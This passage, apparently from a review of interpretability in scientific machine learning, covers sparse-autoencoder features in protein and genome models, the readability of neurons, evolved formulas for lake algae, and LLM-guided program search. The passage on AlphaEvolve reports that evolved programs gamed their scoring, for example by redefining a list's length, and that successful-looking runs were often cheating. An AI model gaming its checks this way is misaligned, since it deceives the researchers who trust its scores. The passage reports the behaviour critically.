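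The researcher also chooses how many features to use, so the number found in a layer depends partly on the settings. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* (2026) trained autoencoders on Evo 2 in 31 configurations, which had 2,048 to 32,768 features and kept only the 4 to 128 strongest each time.

### Features in protein models

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) reports the most detailed test on a scientific network. Simon and Zou studied ESM-2, which learns by predicting hidden amino acids from the rest of a protein's sequence. The version they used has six layers, each of which describes an amino acid with 320 numbers. They trained autoencoders on data from five million proteins. Each autoencoder had 10,240 features, 32 for each of the 320 numbers. They then rescaled every feature so that its highest activity was 1 and adjusted its pattern to compensate,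 as with the doubling and halving in the insect network.

To find out what the features meant, they compared them with Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators have marked binding sites, structural motifs and other regions of known proteins. For each feature and each of 433 such concepts, they computed precision, the share of the feature's active positions that carry the label, and recall, the share of labelled cases that the feature finds. The two combine into a single score,

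F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Ordinary recall would have penalised very specific features. One feature was active at two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. It was never wrong on the 45 examples in the test set, but it covered only 1.1% of the labelled positions, which would give an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised the score to 1. This is reasonable for detecting a domain, but a high score doesn't mean that the feature shows where the domain begins and ends.

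A feature counted as a match for a concept if its F1 score exceeded 0.5 both in the data used to find the match and in held-out proteins. In the best layers, up to 2,548 of the autoencoder's features matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of the original 320 numbers. These counts favour the autoencoder because it had 32 times as many chances to match. The shares that matched were 25% of the features and 14% of the original numbers. The range of concepts is better evidence, since the features covered up to 143 concepts and the original numbers only 15.

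A larger dictionary might cover more concepts by luck, so readers need the control experiment to judge which protein features to take seriously. Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained equally large autoencoders on the result. These produced no features that matched a Swiss-Prot concept but hundreds that matched individual amino acid types, which shows that such simple features can come from the input data alone. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

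A feature can match a label without the model using it. To test whether the model uses such features, Simon and Zou took three that were active on the glycines in collagen-like proteins, where glycine recurs at every third position. When they raised these features at one glycine, the model predicted glycine with higher probability for a hidden amino acid three places later. Raising features for glycine in general affected only the altered position. The three features therefore influence predictions in the expected way, although a repeat at every third position is among the simplest patterns in biology.

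Fewer than a fifth of the features matched any Swiss-Prot label. The researchers asked a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to describe the others from examples and then to predict how active each feature would be on new proteins. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72. One of the descriptions was of a spiral structure that Swiss-Prot does not label.

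Other groups have applied the approach to larger or more specialised protein models. MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* describes a study that spread the activity of 480 neurons over 20,000 nodes and also used Claude to interpret the nodes. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extended the method to the three-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, which the structure predictor ESMFold depends on, and arranged the features in a hierarchy to match the several scales of protein structure.

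*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) used an autoencoder like Simon and Zou's on a model further trained on heat stability measurements of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. The autoencoder never received these measurements directly, but the model had already learned from them, so a feature that tracks stability in such a model is not independent evidence about what makes nanobodies stable.

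### Features in a genome model

Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025) reports a similar analysis of DNA. Goodfire, an interpretability company working with the Arc Institute, replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. For a batch of B positions in the DNA, the program keeps the kB largest feature activities, an average of k per position, and sets the rest to zero. A complicated position can therefore use more features than a simple one.

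Some features were active on protein-coding stretches of DNA, on genes for the RNA molecules that help build proteins, and on prophages, which are viral sequences lodged in bacterial genomes. Others corresponded to the helices and sheets into which a protein folds, although Evo 2 receives only DNA. In one region of the *E. coli* genome, these features lined up with the protein structure predicted by another model, AlphaFold 3. Goodfire concentrated on layer 26 because its features looked most interesting on first inspection, so the published examples are not a fair sample of the whole network.

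*LAMBDA* (2026), a benchmark for finding prophages, later tested the prophage feature independently on all the genomes in its test set. In some genomes the feature was cleanly active in the prophage regions, but in others it was noisy or active mostly elsewhere. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing, averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's internal activity. That score is impressive for a feature that nobody had trained to find prophages. Still, the name "prophage feature" fits some bacteria better than others, which a few well-chosen examples would not have revealed.

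### Have the features led to discoveries?

Simon and Zou found features that were active on proteins lacking the corresponding label in Swiss-Prot. One feature marked a position in the Nudix box, a short motif that binds metal ions. All but one of the proteins on which it was highly active had the Nudix label, and another database, InterPro, listed the motif for the exception. A second feature revealed a missing label for a family of protein-cutting enzymes in the same way. These findings correct Swiss-Prot, but biologists already had the information elsewhere.

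A third feature suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, in proteins with no recorded binding sites. This comes closer to a discovery, but Simon and Zou say it needs further validation. A laboratory could alter the proposed site and measure whether the enzyme still binds the sugar. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, likewise say that features of protein models can help generate hypotheses about biological mechanisms. The confirmations in *InterPLM* came from database records and the structural comparison for Evo 2 came from another model's prediction, so neither was experimental.

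### Are single neurons readable after all?

A sparse autoencoder gives a post hoc explanation of a trained network, so it may not accurately reflect what the network computes, as with any post hoc explanation. Researchers use it because the network's original neurons are hard to read.

Nick Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neural networks are mostly clean. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had earlier helped build the case against this view. The most famous example in that case was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, the median neuron in Anthropic's study of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

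Cammarata now thinks researchers misread this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions did not combine unrelated things either. The smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had several.

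A neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction is a "neuron pole". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. In Cammarata's account, many neurons that seem to mix concepts have grown outwards from a single concept. For example, a neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one considers.

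In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reach a compatible result by examining what a neuron contributes to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a question about password-cracking software and for another about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper and for John, the Gospel writer. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

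This test only covers concepts that a neuron contributes "at once", so a neuron that contributed two unrelated concepts at different times would pass, but a reader would still need to know which one applied. Shone and Dunlap also confirm that facts are spread across neurons, since researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. They found that these neurons generally represent related concepts, so the fact remains readable even though no single neuron holds it.

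The strongest evidence that neuron descriptions are accurate, not just plausible, comes from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. The researchers had AI agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gave the descriptions to a second model, which distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When they replaced a neuron's activity with activity simulated from its description, they reversed 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching it off. These results apply to strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix concepts.

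They also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in error to 23 open models. Within each of four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

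Controlling a model's behaviour on a single narrow task can take far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 were enough for one grammar task. They also found that neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders.

These results are compatible if we distinguish between Lipton's senses of interpretability. Cammarata and the others offer good evidence that large language models are more decomposable than researchers believed in 2023, because many of their parts have a plain meaning. The models are still far from simulatable, since nobody can follow 286,000 neurons through one prediction, even if each neuron is clear.

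### From language models to scientific networks

Cammarata's 90% and the 46 readable neurons in ESM-2 describe different things, so they don't show that protein models are messier than language models. Each layer of these models keeps a running list of numbers for every word or amino acid. It also contains small networks, of the kind in the equation above, that read the list and add their results to it. The work on language models concerns the hidden units of those networks, while Simon and Zou used "neurons" for the 320 entries of the list. A hidden unit has its own switching point, which makes it somewhat distinct from other units. An entry in the list is more like one coordinate on a map, and a concept can correspond to any combination of entries. *InterPLM* therefore leaves open whether the hidden units of ESM-2 are readable.

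At least some scientific networks will probably be harder to interpret. Researchers could name the "John" neuron because they already knew what John was. A genome model may contain a unit that responds just as selectively to something biologists have never described, but that selectivity would not tell them what it is. Network design also matters, as the retrained InceptionV1 shows. Layer 26 of Evo 2 is a StripedHyena layer, unlike the transformer layers in the language models, so results on one type need checking on the other.

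A small ecological or hydrological network differs even more from the language models. They learned from enormous amounts of text, whereas an ecologist may have data from 200 sites. With so few records, a hidden unit's weights can largely reflect noise, as probably happened in the network that Kingston and colleagues trained with 12 irrelevant inputs. The work on language models does not suggest that such a unit has a meaning to find.

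Even a readable unit shows only what the network represents, which may be no more causal than distance to the road in the plant survey. Protein models have a subtler version of this problem. Simon and Zou cite evidence that these models mainly store which amino acids have changed together during evolution and have learned little of the physics of folding. A feature that marks binding sites may therefore depend on resemblance to known protein families, and could fail on a newly designed protein with no relatives.

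## What does evolutionary search find, and can a scientist read it?

A trained neural network is a formula too long to read. Genetic programming searches for a short formula that predicts well by repeatedly selecting, combining and altering candidates. The best-known ecological example is a five-symbol formula for the algae in a Japanese lake.

### How genetic programming builds a formula

Genetic programming stores each formula as a tree of operations. The tree for 4600/S + T has a plus sign at the top. One branch below it is T, and the other is a division sign with 4600 and S beneath it. The tree has five nodes. Unlike a decision tree, it contains no questions. Every branch is itself a valid formula, so the program can replace any branch with any other and still have a formula it can calculate.

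In *Predictive Modelling of Plankton Dynamics in Freshwater Lakes using Genetic Programming*, Whigham and Recknagel (1999) started with 500 random formulas, each at most five levels deep. The formulas could contain arithmetic, logarithms, powers and hyperbolic functions. A formula's fitness was its root mean square error on the training data. The program kept adding new formulas and tended to remove the weakest.

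Most new formulas came from crossover, in which two parent formulas swap branches. For example, if 4600/S + T and N × (T − 10) swap the branches 4600/S and T − 10, the offspring are (T − 10) + T and N × 4600/S. The program also used mutation, which replaces a branch with a randomly generated one. Most offspring are worse than their parents, so the method depends on selection.

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, an open-source program that selects parents by tournament. PySR draws a small random group of formulas and picks the best with probability p, the second best with probability p(1 − p), the third with p(1 − p)², and so on. With p = 0.9, the second best wins about one tournament in eleven. This gives weaker formulas a chance to reproduce, which helps because a poor formula may contain a useful branch.

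Random changes are slow to reach a constant such as 4600.42. A formula with the right shape but the wrong constants scores badly, so the search may discard it. Whigham and Recknagel therefore added hill climbing, typically at the end of a run, to make small changes to the constants and keep those that help. PySR tunes constants throughout the search, in a repeated cycle of evolving, simplifying and tuning. It simplifies only occasionally, because a redundant formula can be a step towards a useful one. For example, algebra reduces x·x − x·x to zero, but a single mutation could have turned it into x·x − x·y.

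### Bloat and the list of best formulas

Evolved formulas tend to grow without predicting any better, a problem known as bloat. The formula T + S − S makes the same predictions as T, but it may have an advantage in the search, because a change inside a branch that does nothing doesn't affect the predictions, while a change to a short formula usually makes them worse. A given function can also be written in many more long ways than short ones, so random variation tends to make formulas longer.

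In *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, Aldeia (2025) lists unnecessary complexity among the field's long-standing problems. Algebra can remove a redundant term such as S − S, but not a branch that barely changes the predictions. Aldeia groups expressions by their predictions, so that the search can replace a branch with a smaller one that gives nearly the same values. The resulting models were simpler and more accurate. Tuning the constants also improved accuracy, but it increased running time and formula size.

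The traditional remedy is to put a price on size, as pruning does with the leaves of a decision tree:

score = prediction error + price × number of nodes.

The penalty on formula size is hard to set in advance. If it is too high, the search never gets beyond trivial formulas, and if it is too low, bloat returns. PySR instead adjusts the penalty as it runs, raising it for sizes that have recently been common in the population. The search therefore works on short and long formulas at the same time, and it returns the most accurate formula found at each size.

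Take the insect from earlier, whose harm is the gap |x1 − x2| between its hatching date and the date its food plant comes into leaf. Suppose both dates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the researcher allows only addition, subtraction, multiplication and squaring. The list could then include these formulas:

| Nodes | Formula | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.236 |
| 4 | (x1 − x2)² | 0.183 |
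| 6 | (x1 − x2)² + 0.17 | 0.075 |
| 8 | 1.14 (x1 − x2)² + 0.14 | 0.069 |

The error falls steeply up to six nodes and hardly at all afterwards, so a scientist would probably choose the six-node formula. An ecologist could learn from it that only the mismatch matters, and that early and late hatching are equally bad. But it also predicts a harm of 0.17 for an insect that hatches on exactly the right day. If the researcher had allowed absolute values, the list would have contained |x1 − x2|, with four nodes and no error. The ecologist could not tell from the list that the search had missed a simpler and more accurate formula.

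Cranmer thinks the equation that gives the most insight is often one that balances accuracy with simplicity, rather than the most accurate one. PySR measures an equation's complexity by counting its nodes by default, but users can set their own complexity score for each operation. A particle physicist could give the dilogarithm a low score, for example, because it is common in particle physics, though very strange to someone who studies fluids.

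### A five-symbol formula for Lake Kasumigaura

Lake Kasumigaura is a large, shallow lake in south-eastern Japan, with so many nutrients that harmful blue-green algae bloom there. Whigham and Recknagel wanted to predict its chlorophyll-a, a pigment that biologists measure to estimate the total amount of algae. They had ten years of daily data. They trained on eight of them and kept 1986 and 1993 for testing. One run produced the formula

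chlorophyll = 4600.42/S + T,

where T is the water temperature in degrees Celsius and S is the Secchi depth in centimetres. Secchi depth is a measure of how clear the water is. A biologist lowers a disc into the lake and notes the depth at which it disappears from view.

On the two test years, the formula had a root mean square error of 41.83, compared with 41.78 for a neural network. A process model, with terms for photosynthesis, respiration and grazing, did much worse, with an error of 91.46. Its constants came from laboratory tests and fieldwork, and when the researchers let each one vary by up to 20% to fit the training years, the error fell to 46.75. Several constants ended at the 20% limit, so a wider range might have lowered the error further, though the constants would have agreed less well with the laboratory results.

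An error of about 42 is large, since the standard deviation of chlorophyll in the data is 42.5 and predicting the average every day would give about the same error over all ten years. The test was harder than that comparison suggests, because the 1986 bloom was far bigger than any in the training years. Still, the five-symbol formula matched a network with the same training and test data.

The formula is easy to check by hand. The average Secchi depth was 85.43 cm and the average temperature 16.36 °C, which gives

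4600.42/85.43 + 16.36 = 53.85 + 16.36 = 70.2.

The average chlorophyll was 74.4 µg per litre, so the formula is about right for a typical day. Secchi depth matters more than temperature in the formula. If Secchi depth falls by one standard deviation, to 40.86 cm, the prediction rises to 129, while a one-standard-deviation rise in temperature adds less than 8.

Algae cloud the water, so a low Secchi depth is partly an effect of the algae. A lake scientist would see at once that the formula largely infers the algae from one of their effects. Whigham and Recknagel did not give the search any past values, so the formula doesn't use last week's clarity to forecast this week's bloom. It is closer to a conversion from one measurement of the algae to another. It would also fail if a storm stirred up mud from the bottom of the shallow lake, because it would predict a bloom from the murky water. The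 formula doesn't include phosphate, so a manager can't use it to find out whether less phosphate would help.

The units do not match either. The constant 4600.42 can have whatever units convert a depth into a concentration, but T is a temperature, and the formula adds it directly to a concentration. This assumes that each extra degree adds exactly 1 µg of chlorophyll per litre, regardless of temperature or nutrient supply. The amount added also depends on the temperature scale. With T in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, the same formula would add 61 µg per litre on an average day instead of 16. The search probably kept T without a coefficient because one would have had to arise by chance, and the gain from a better coefficient may have been small.

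A reader can find these faults in only a minute, which is an argument for readable models. The network may depend on Secchi depth in the same way, but nobody could tell by looking at its weights. Test scores would not reveal the problem in either model, because algae clouded the water in the test years too.

### Different runs, different formulas

Other runs at Lake Kasumigaura gave other formulas, including one with a slightly lower error (40.67) made of nested fractions involving solar radiation, nitrate, phosphate, temperature and Secchi depth. Every symbol in that formula has a plain meaning, but a reader still couldn't say what happens to the algae when nitrate rises. The formula is therefore a counterexample to Zhou and colleagues' argument that evolutionary search can ensure interpretable models by building them from interpretable components.

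Whigham and Recknagel then rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1 and limited the formulas to six levels. They sometimes lowered the limit during the run to break up partial solutions and make the search rebuild them. The resulting short formula used nitrate, Secchi depth and temperature. It had an error of 37.08 and missed the peak of the 1986 bloom. Another formula, which they started on part of the 1984 data, used only nitrate and Secchi depth and captured the peak. They report the same error for both formulas, but the predictions are visibly different, so one of the figures may be a misprint.

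Secchi depth is the only input that appears in all four formulas. As with the near-best decision trees, such agreement is some reason to take an input seriously, but Secchi depth is the input that the algae themselves affect. Repeating the search shows which inputs reliably help to predict, but not whether they are causes or consequences.

The improvement from 41.83 to 37.08 is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers compared the runs on the test years. Suppose ten formulas all had a true error of 41, and their scores on two years scattered around it with a standard deviation of 2. The best of the ten would score about 38 on average, by luck. A fair test of the winning formula would need another year that wasn't used to choose it. The two test years were also very different, and Whigham and Recknagel acknowledge that their models could not predict both well.

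*Comparative application of artificial neural networks and genetic algorithms* (Recknagel, Bobbin and colleagues, 2002), a later study of the same lake, predicted algal blooms seven days ahead. The evolved models again did better than neural networks and were easier to explain. Forecasting a week ahead is more useful because a manager can know how murky the water is this week before next week's bloom.

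### Evolved rules for two Dutch lakes

Talib, Recknagel and colleagues (2005), in *Use of Recurrent ANN and Hybrid EA for the Prediction of Phytoplankton*, evolved rules of the form "if a condition holds, use this formula, otherwise use that one" instead of single formulas. Genetic programming evolved the structure of the rules, and a separate genetic algorithm tuned the constants. For simplicity, the researchers allowed only one rule per model. They ran the search 100 times on each dataset.

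The lakes were Veluwemeer and Wolderwijd, which had suffered from *Oscillatoria*, a harmful blue-green alga. Managers flushed the lakes and treated the waste water from 1979, and later changed the food web. In Wolderwijd they removed three quarters of the bream and introduced young pike. *Scenedesmus*, a harmless green alga, became more common. Talib and colleagues predicted both algae five days ahead and tested the predictions on data from 1978, 1985 and 1993, one year from each period of management. They compared the rules with a recurrent neural network, which feeds information from earlier time steps back into its calculation. The scores are R², for which 1 is a perfect fit.

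| Alga and lake | Recurrent network | Evolved rule |
|---|---|---|
| *Oscillatoria*, Veluwemeer | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| *Oscillatoria*, Wolderwijd | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| *Scenedesmus*, Veluwemeer | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| *Scenedesmus*, Wolderwijd | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The 0.91 comes from the plotted results; the paper's text gives 0.92. The rules did about as well as the network in Wolderwijd and better in Veluwemeer. But these scores overstate the accuracy of both methods, because Talib and colleagues calculated R² from a regression line through the origin, which ignores errors of scale. A model whose predictions were all double the true values would score as well as a correct one. Both models overestimated *Oscillatoria* in 1985, after nutrient control had begun.

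The rules for *Oscillatoria* relied mainly on chlorophyll-a, Secchi depth, silica and water temperature. The *Scenedesmus* rules used chlorophyll-a, phosphate, silica, pH and temperature. Talib and colleagues took chlorophyll and temperature as signs of competition for light, since blue-green algae grow relatively well in dim water. Neither alga needs much silica, but diatoms do, so the researchers took silica as an indirect sign of competition from diatoms.

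The diatom explanation is clever and testable. The conclusion about light is weaker, because both algae contain chlorophyll-a. A rule that predicts *Oscillatoria* from chlorophyll may largely be predicting next week's algae from this week's, which is sensible for a forecast but does little to explain why the algae are there. Talib and colleagues saw this problem and wrote that leaving chlorophyll-a out of the inputs would make knowledge discovery more robust. The same doubt applies to pH. They treated it as an influence on the algae, but algae also raise the pH of the water when they take up carbon dioxide.

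### When the search evolves something other than a formula

Ecologists have also used evolutionary search to map where species live. GARP, the program that Wiley and colleagues applied to marine fishes, evolves a set of if-then rules of several types. One type is an envelope, such as "if the water is between 8 and 15 °C and less than 200 m deep, the species is present". Another contains a logistic regression, a weighted sum of inputs that the program turns into a probability. A scientist can easily dispute a single envelope, but a whole set of rules is harder to follow because rules of different types overlap and the reader needs to know which one takes precedence. Because GARP's results differ between runs, ecologists have often run it many times and added up the maps. The combined map has no single set of rules behind it, so it is harder to interpret, just as a forest is harder to interpret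 than a single decision tree.

A search can also evolve whole decision trees. Grubinger, Zeileis and Pfeiffer describe a program for this in *evtree*. It starts with 100 trees that each ask one random question. It then adds questions, removes them, changes their inputs or thresholds, and exchanges branches between trees. For classification, the program minimises

2 × number of misclassified records + number of leaves × ln(number of records).

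With 1,300 records, an extra leaf adds a penalty of 7.17, so it has to correct at least four mistakes to improve the tree's score. Each new tree competes only with its own parent for a place in the population, which prevents slight variations on one good tree from taking over.

Evolutionary search has the clearest advantage when the effect of one input depends on another, as with a plant that grows where it is warm and wet or cool and dry. Grubinger and colleagues simulated a harder version of this pattern, a chessboard of 16 squares with six irrelevant inputs. The evolved trees classified 93.2% of new cases correctly with an average of 14.4 leaves, while greedy CART trees classified 69.1% correctly with an average of 16.6. On 17 other datasets, the evolved trees were significantly more accurate than CART on 12 and slightly less accurate on one. They were not generally smaller, since they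 had significantly more leaves on nine datasets and fewer on seven.

Evolving a tree does not make it more stable. Grubinger and colleagues warn that repeated runs on larger datasets can give very different trees with similar scores. They consider this harmless when the tree only has to predict well and make sense, but not when a scientist wants to interpret the relationships behind the splits.

Linear genetic programming evolves a list of instructions, much like machine code. A program for Lake Kasumigaura might divide 4600.42 by S and store the result in r, multiply T by itself and store that in q, add T to r, and return r. This computes the five-symbol formula. The reader has to keep track of what r contains at each step and notice that the instruction involving q doesn't affect the result. This is easy with three useful instructions, but a program with two hundred would be unreadable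 without software to delete the idle ones and rewrite the rest as a formula. Such rewriting doesn't help when the search evolves a neural network, as NEAT does, because the weights of an evolved network are no easier to interpret than those of a trained one.

### Programs proposed by a language model

In recent systems, a large language model replaces random mutation. FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, was an early example. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) classes it as genetic programming because it still keeps a population of programs and selects the ones that score well. The language model is given some of the better programs and writes a new one, which the system runs and scores. Because the model was trained on a great deal of human code, its changes are much less likely to be nonsense than an exchange of random branches.

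DeepMind's researchers used FunSearch on the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. FunSearch evolved a short function that gives each point a priority, rather than the set itself, and a fixed procedure then built a set from those priorities. Some of the sets were larger than any that mathematicians had known. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, says of the programs, "When I study them, I learn something." The team discovered symmetries in the solutions by studying the programs, then improved the search by restricting it to symmetric solutions. Physicists who used FunSearch to simplify Feynman integrals, calculations that arise in particle physics, likewise report in *Explainable AI-assisted Optimization for Feynman Integral Reduction* (2025) that its programs are typically interpretable.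 Experts can take a program that works on easy cases and extend it to harder ones.

*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) raises the philosophical objection that FunSearch had to repeat its main loop millions of times, and no person could survey all the cases it tried. In Lipton's terms, the resulting program is readable but the search lacks algorithmic transparency. This hardly matters for the cap set problem, because anyone can check that a set contains no three points on a line. An ecologist who gets a formula from such a search can only score it on limited data, and so has more reason to care how many candidates the search tried before one fitted.

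FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves whole files with hundreds of lines, according to Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, who tested it on 67 problems for *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They usually ran it in a "search mode", in which the evolved program searches for a good mathematical object. They found these programs hard to interpret, although mathematicians could still study the resulting objects. In a "generalizer mode", they asked for a program that solves the problem at every size, which requires the program to contain some general pattern.

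One problem given to AlphaEvolve in generalizer mode was to find the smallest possible Nikodym sets, which are sets in a finite space that satisfy a condition about lines. AlphaEvolve proposed a construction from complicated surfaces that was difficult to analyse. The mathematicians simplified it by hand, added ideas from probability and arrived at a better construction, which one of them, Terence Tao, developed in a separate paper. Georgiev and colleagues also found that showing AlphaEvolve only the solutions for small cases helped it produce interpretable programs. With less data to fit, the search seemed more likely to find a basic idea.

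Most users don't read the code. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The programs could exceed 1,000 lines, and the mathematicians judged them mainly by score charts, the objects the programs produced and pictures of those objects. This approach led to several published papers, but it also allowed programs to exploit loopholes in the scoring. One program defined a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. One user reported that when a run seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. The code was transparent in principle, since anyone who read the right line would have spotted the redefined length immediately, but its size kept people from reading it.

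Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary search systems on mathematical and programming tasks. On the mathematical tasks, the best program typically had a third more lines and 70% more numerical constants than the starting program. The scores improved too, so the added code is not necessarily bloat. But about 30% of the lines that a typical run added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier.

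Much of the improvement came from adjusting constants. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from partway through the runs and tuned only their constants, with 24 evaluations each. In 13 cases the result equalled or beat the best program of the entire run. A scientist who studies the final program for a new idea may therefore find one that was already present partway through the run, now with better constants. The researchers also took 36 points at which a run had set a new best score and gave the language model the same prompt ten more times. It almost never wrote the same program again, though the new programs typically recovered about three quarters of the score. The program a scientist reads is thus one of many that the same search could have produced.

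LLM-SR uses a language model's knowledge of science to guide the search for equations that fit data. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) introduces DisCo, which evolves short programs that describe how people learn, plan and remember. DisCo scores them on how well they predict people's choices, with a penalty for each adjustable parameter. On all three tasks tested, its programs scored better on average than established models from psychology.

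The results depended on where the search began. On the learning task, five runs that started from a bare template ended with nearly identical scores, averaging 70.6, where lower is better and the established model scored 76.1. Five runs that started from the established model averaged 74.5, and at least one did no better than that model. On the planning task, however, starting from an established model helped. Starting from an established model may produce a program that is more familiar and easier to read, but it may also keep the search from finding a better one.

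Kwon and colleagues check for two faults that a good score can hide. One part of DisCo prompts the language model to remove parameters that nearly duplicate others or hardly differ between people. This limits bloat and makes it more reasonable to treat a parameter as a trait of a person. Another part rejects programs that use information a person could not have had when making the choice, which it detects by scrambling the data from later trials and testing whether the earlier predictions change. Without the second check, the search tended to produce programs that broke the constraints of the task, and their parameters were less consistently related to independent psychological measures.

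The same check would not have rejected the formula for Lake Kasumigaura. The formula uses Secchi depth from the same day as the chlorophyll, so scrambling later data would not change its predictions. A reader has to know that algae make water cloudy to see what is wrong with the formula.

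## Do people understand the models that are called readable?

A lake scientist can see what is wrong with the five-symbol formula for Lake Kasumigaura, but only by working through it and remembering that algae cloud the water. Writers on readable models usually assume that readers have this kind of knowledge and will do this work. *Introduction to using symbolic regression for interpretable machine learning in healthcare*, for example, presents such formulas as compact and open to inspection. Several research groups have tested the assumption by asking people questions about small decision trees and formulas, with mixed results.

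### Small decision trees

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared these three formats for presenting a classification model. Participants classified a case, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded their speed, accuracy and confidence. Participants did best with a decision table in which each case matches exactly one entry, ahead of both trees and rules. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, point out that all the participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. The result therefore concerns beginners, but it counts against the view that trees are the most readable models.

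Piltaver and colleagues ran a larger test using only decision trees. They chose a dataset of 101 animals, so that everyone would know the subject, and built trees with 3 to 11 leaves. Of the 69 participants, 52 finished all 98 questions: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other computing specialists.

People got 97.6% of answers right when they followed a tree to classify an animal, and 96.0% when they checked a statement against the tree. They did worse when they had to work out which of an animal's properties would need to change for the tree to classify it differently. Experts got 96% right on this task and students 83%.

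The hardest task, and the closest to scientific work, was to name the unusual property that led the tree to put a few members of a class in a different leaf from the rest. For example, if a tree separated flightless birds from other birds, the answer was that they do not fly. Experts found the property 89% of the time and students only 64%, although the trees had at most 11 leaves and the students had taken at least an introductory data-mining course. This suggests that people who can follow a path to its prediction may still miss a pattern that the tree contains.

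Presentation mattered too. On a scale from −3 to 3, people preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by an average of 1.92, but they preferred a drawn tree to the same tree in plain text by 2.31. Some of that second preference may come from habit, because the survey had used the drawn style throughout. People also preferred real names to meaningless labels by 1.54. If an ecologist publishes a tree with a column called "var_17", the tree is much less readable than the same model with a real name there.

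### Counting leaves and symbols

Testing how well people understand a model is slow, so researchers usually measure readability by size. They count the leaves or levels in a tree and the symbols or operations in a formula. *Pareto-Optimal Fronts for Benchmarking Symbolic Regression Algorithms*, for example, judges formulas by how well they fit the data for their length.

For small trees, the number of leaves is a good guide to how difficult people consider them. Across the 11 trees that Piltaver and colleagues asked people to rate, the number of leaves had a correlation of 0.97 with the average difficulty rating, compared with 0.57 for depth. But even the tree rated hardest had an average rating below "difficult", so the study provides little evidence about big trees. The benchmark by Billa and colleagues counts trees of up to 64 leaves as simulatable, which is nearly six times as many leaves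 as the largest tree in this experiment had.

How people performed on a particular question depended most on how far down the tree they had to go to answer it, and less on the number of leaves. In the classification task, deeper answers took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and people rated them as significantly harder in 16.

Two trees with the same number of leaves can differ greatly in this respect. Suppose two trees have eight leaves each. The first is balanced, so every leaf is three questions down. The second is a chain, in which each question sends half of the remaining records to a leaf. Its deepest leaves are seven questions down, but the average record needs only about two questions. The trees score the same if we count leaves, and the chain scores worse if we count levels, even though it is quicker to use for most records. Piltaver and colleagues therefore recommend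 putting the most common and important cases near the top.

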